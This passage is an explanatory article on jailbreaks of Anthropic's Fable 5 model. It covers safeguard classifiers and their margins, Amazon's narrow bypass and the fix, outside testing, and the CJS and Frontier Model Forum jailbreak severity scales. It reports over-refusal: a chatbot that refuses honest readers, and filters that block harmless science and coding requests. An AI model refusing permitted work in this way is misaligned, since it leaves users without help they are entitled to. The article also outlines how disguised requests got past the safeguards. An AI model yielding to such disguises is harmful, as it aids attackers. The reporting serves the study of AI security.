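At the lower threshold, the disguise gets the user only the plot of the first chapter, which reveals nothing important. But the chatbot now also refuses honest readers who ask about that chapter directly.

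Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 were of this minor sort, producing answers inside the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous answers just beyond it. It distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behavior.

The margin is hard to set for software flaws. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it considers a search for easier flaws low-risk. A request to check code could turn up either kind, and a classifier that takes only the request as input can't predict how hard the flaw will be to find. This probably explains why stricter cyber filters tend to interrupt ordinary programming.

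The margin already caused problems for users at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published on June 19, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second. When refusals counted as wrong answers, it scored 55.56% and fell to 94th. Because these are science questions, the biology and chemistry filters probably caused more of the refusals than the cyber filter did.

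In another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the safeguards lowered performance.

Anthropic can move the margin without replacing the model. After changes in August, the classifier blocked many fewer harmless biology requests than at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company kept a wide margin for cyber requests on Fable 5.1, released in September, because that model was better at cyberattacks. Even so, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.

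### Did the new classifier fix the weakness?

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a user who triggers the block may still learn about them. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't. But for the flaws in Amazon's report, the new classifier may have affected which model gives the answer more than whether users can get it.

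Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't publish a figure. A rule that matched only Amazon's wording would hardly affect people debugging their own programs, so the classifier must cover a much wider range of requests.

It is less clear whether the defense works against the whole class of attacks. The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" in the report, and Anthropic gave no results for reworded versions or other ways to disguise the same task.

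Even if 99% of attempts are blocked, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent tries. Anthropic says that in the rare cases when an attack gets through, the answer may lack enough detail to help the attacker. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should help it notice repeated attempts.

Two outside groups have tested Fable 5's safeguards, but neither has published a test of this repair. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Because that description included the earlier safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed, the assessment doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

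FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the model's return and announced in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". This overstates the result, because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, which excluded narrow bypasses like Amazon's. Only someone with Amazon's prompts could properly check the fix for that bypass, by rewording the prompts and trying again.

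### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose researchers found the bypass also helped write the rules for judging such findings. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on the first draft on July 3.

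The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
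- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Suppose anyone can copy a jailbreak from a public forum and it works on the first try, but the chatbot only finds one flaw in one shop's website, which free scanners also find. The jailbreak would score high on weaponization and discoverability, but its capability gain is zero. Under Anthropic's rules, scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

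The other jailbreak gets expert-level help that existing tools can't match, with everything from breaking into networks to writing ransomware. It scores 4, the maximum, for capability gain and gets full scores on the other three criteria, which makes it CJS-4. If only a trusted tester knew about it, its discoverability score would be zero and its total would be lower. A leak would then raise the score without any change to the jailbreak itself.

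Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

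By this logic, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report. The scale's first test is therefore Anthropic's main argument from June. The test is sensible, because something a free scanner can do hardly warrants an emergency response. But somebody has to judge what existing tools can do, and a developer has an obvious interest in concluding that its jailbroken model added nothing.

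The score also depends on the models competitors release. If another company released a model as capable as Fable 5 with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated less severe, even though attackers would have gained a second way to do the same harm.

### Who gets heard

Anthropic runs its program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, the one without a nondisclosure agreement, on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies. For the most severe reports, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

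In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso called the program a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks. He pointed out that ChatGPT's ordinary bug bounty still excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic's program is also narrow, and doesn't cover ways to make Claude reveal its system prompt, since Anthropic publishes those prompts.

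Amazon didn't need a program like this, because it invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The government acted on a finding by Amazon's researchers within three days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks later. Barton-Cooper, by contrast, sent SpaceXAI evidence of chemical weapons guidance and got an automatic reply. The comparison isn't exact because the two reports involved different companies, but few independent researchers could expect any developer to respond to them as Anthropic did to Amazon.

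The shutdown is evidence that a government may act on a narrow jailbreak before outsiders have had a chance to check how serious it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite it as an example of why narrow jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence for that, because nobody has publicly shown that this jailbreak enabled any harm.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

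In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so its framework is more likely to be widely used than one from a single company. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's July draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework, though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the latter.

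| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| What earns that score | Expert-level results, or major help to experts, with severe consequences | Attack abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
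| Highest final rating | Critical | Critical |

The Forum groups the first two criteria as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds the results. Like Anthropic, it measures capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time, and gives this criterion the most influence over the final rating. It also warns that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and says developers should still deal with it through their normal policies.

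On the Forum's scale for capability gain, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model but offers attackers nothing new would fit the descriptions of both the top score and zero. Zero presumably applies, because the Forum considers a jailbreak with no advantage over existing tools meaningless for its rating.

The scope criterion is also rather coarse. A jailbreak gets the maximum score of 3 if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. One that works on ten kinds gets the same score, so readers can't tell from the score which jailbreaks are universal, the type testers worry about most.

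Developers have little reason to adopt the framework yet. Kumari reported in *Explained* on November 9 that the Forum would test it on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

Comments might usefully address what happens after a jailbreak is rated. All four criteria describe the attack, and none measures whether the developer's fix also stops reworded versions. A company could correctly rate a jailbreak as critical and then block only the prompt in the report, and the score would not show that the weakness remained.
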